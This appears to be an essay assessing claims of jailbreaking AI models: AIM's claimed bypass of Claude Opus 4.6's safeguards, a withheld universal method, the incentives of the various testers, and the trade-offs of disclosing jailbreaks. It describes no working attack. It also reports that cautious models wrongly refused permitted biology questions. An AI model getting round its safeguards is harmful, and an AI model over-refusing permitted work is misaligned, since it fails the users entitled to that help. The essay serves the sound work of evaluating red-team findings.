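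AIM's claim that it bypassed the safeguards "in just 30 minutes following its release" could mean half an hour of work or half an hour after launch. AIM also calls the weakness "near-universal" without giving the number of requests tried or answered. AIM's release names no outside grader, includes no baseline, and doesn't compare the answers with public sources.

AIM bases its explanation on Anthropic's own figures, which show that Opus 4.6 refused one category of requests about 14% of the time, down from about 60% for an earlier model. That change could well have weakened the model's refusals, but it wouldn't explain how the answers got past a separate classifier.

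CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* repeats the release almost word for word and adds no test. No reply from Anthropic or independent reproduction of the claimed bypass appears to be public, and AIM doesn't say whether it reported the method to Anthropic.

The press release's claim may still be true, since AISI's automated attack, published the same month, also got past Anthropic's classifiers. But that attack is much better evidence of a weakness, and the press release adds very little to it.

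Security companies announce jailbreaks after many big model launches. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) describes two made the day after GPT-5 came out. SPLX ran some of its tests without the standing instructions that a finished product normally gives the model.

If announcements like these followed 95% of launches of fragile models and 80% of launches of robust ones (invented figures), an announcement would raise the probability that a model is fragile from 50% to only 54%. Any stronger conclusion would have to rest on the details in the announcement, and AIM's release contains few.

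### The withheld method of July 2026

In July 2026, a jailbreaker claimed to have a method that worked against all the major models, but withheld it. If the claim is true, the method would be more serious than anything FAR.AI found that month. It would also be surprising, because FAR.AI found that some techniques worked widely but others helped only on certain models or subjects, and none of its attacks was universal on Sol or Fable 5.

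A single method could work on every model. AISI jailbroke both Sol and Fable 5 for cyber tasks, and companies train their models and classifiers in similar ways. But "worked" could mean anything from getting one rude answer to completing a long hacking task, and outsiders can't apply the seven questions to a method they can't see. No public test of the method seems to have followed.

A claimant's record helps only a little in weighing conflicting findings. Anthropic disputed Pliny the Liberator's June claims about Fable 5. Pliny has repeatedly got models to produce text they should have refused, which makes a claim about refusals believable but is much weaker support for a claim about classifiers.

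The July claim is worth a developer's time to investigate, since the method might be real and a private check takes little effort. It shouldn't change anyone else's estimate much. The best reason to take it seriously is that someone who had such a method and cared about safety would withhold it, but someone without one could behave in exactly the same way.

### What each side has to gain

Developers know the most about their own safeguards, and their reports can be surprisingly candid. OpenAI reported that AISI had succeeded in every round, though it could have left this out. That admission deserves more trust than a favourable statement would, because it runs against the company's interest.

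Developers choose the wording, and often the testers, and they can limit what those testers publish. METR (2026), which independently evaluates AI models, disclosed that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Companies have good reasons to check for leaked secrets, but readers can't tell what a review changed or discouraged the testers from writing.

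Security companies have relevant skills and reputations to protect. AIM, for example, says its researchers have published nine peer-reviewed papers at leading conferences. A company whose claims repeatedly turn out to be wrong should eventually lose clients, but only if others can check those claims.

AIM sells automated red teaming and real-time guardrails, so it profits if readers think the built-in safeguards are weak. It also lists OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, as a client. None of this shows that AIM exaggerated. A security company working for a developer can have the opposite incentive, so the same company could plausibly overstate a finding in an advertisement and understate one in a report for a client.

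Government institutes don't sell guardrails, and AISI has reported problems that are unwelcome to developers. Its access also lets it test things that outsiders can't.

That access is also the main reason for caution, because developers can withdraw it. But AISI has a reason to find weaknesses too, since it would struggle to justify its budget if it never found any. There is no reason to assume these two pressures cancel out. Davies describes working with the companies to find, report and fix attacks, which is a sensible way to improve safeguards but makes AISI partly a colleague of the companies it tests.

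Some nonprofit testers publish rules to try to address these problems. SecureBio follows its own principles, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. When it tested Sol, it accepted OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance from the model but kept control of its methods. It published Sol's 66% refusal rate alongside the much higher rates of the best models. But it also thanked OpenAI and said it hoped to work more with developers, so it too depends on access.

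SecureBio may also be wrong about which questions a model should refuse, even if it isn't trying to please anyone. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which describes the test behind the 66%, the most cautious models tended to answer fewer of the permitted questions. Most of the permitted questions they wrongly refused were close to dangerous subjects, and a different panel of biologists might have decided that models should refuse some of them. Finding this kind of bias requires reading the questions or having someone else sort them, because knowing who paid for the test wouldn't reveal it.

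### Should finders publish the details?

Publishing a jailbreak lets others check it. Outsiders could spend an afternoon running AIM's method on Opus 4.6 with the classifiers on and answer most of the questions the press release leaves open. Publication also puts pressure on a company that is slow to respond and warns other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

One objection to publishing a universal jailbreak is that attackers can use it. It takes skill to find but may take none to copy, so publication gives it to unskilled attackers, whom safeguards otherwise stop best. A repair may also block only the published wording, leaving close variants available to anyone who understood the idea.

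Whether the finder of a jailbreak should stay silent, publish it or report it privately depends on how many attackers can use it and for how long. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two attackers already know the jailbreak. If the finder stays silent, the developer discovers it after 180 days, which gives the attackers 360 attacker-days of use. If the finder publishes at once, 100 attackers use it but the developer fixes it in 5 days, for a total of 500. If the finder reports it privately and the developer takes 30 days to fix it, the total is 60.

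Private reporting leads to far fewer attacker-days than immediate publication unless the developer ignores the report. If the fix took a year, the total would be 730 attacker-days, more than if the finder had published immediately. Finders can reduce that risk by setting a publication date, as security researchers often do with software flaws. The date is useful mainly as a threat, because attackers still get the method if the developer misses the deadline.

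Timm and colleagues sent the companies the full report, then published their results with details of the successful jailbreaks redacted. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can apply for the unredacted version. This allows some reproduction without giving everyone the attacks. However, FAR.AI decides who counts as established, and critics with no institution may find it hardest to get a copy.

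There is less reason to delay publishing a jailbreak when a model is open-weight, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Pliny publicly posted a jailbreak of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models when they came out, although OpenAI had just launched a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks. Waiting for a fix would have protected few existing copies. Publication helped people with little skill the most, but it probably did limited extra harm, since people with some skill can remove the refusals anyway.

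Someone who finds a jailbreak but doesn't want to publish it can still provide evidence. The July claimant could give the method to AISI or another tester, who would run it on questions the claimant hadn't seen and report only which models failed, in which subjects and how often. That would answer most of the seven questions without making the prompts public. Both the finder and the companies would have to trust the tester, and some finders distrust anyone who works closely with developers.
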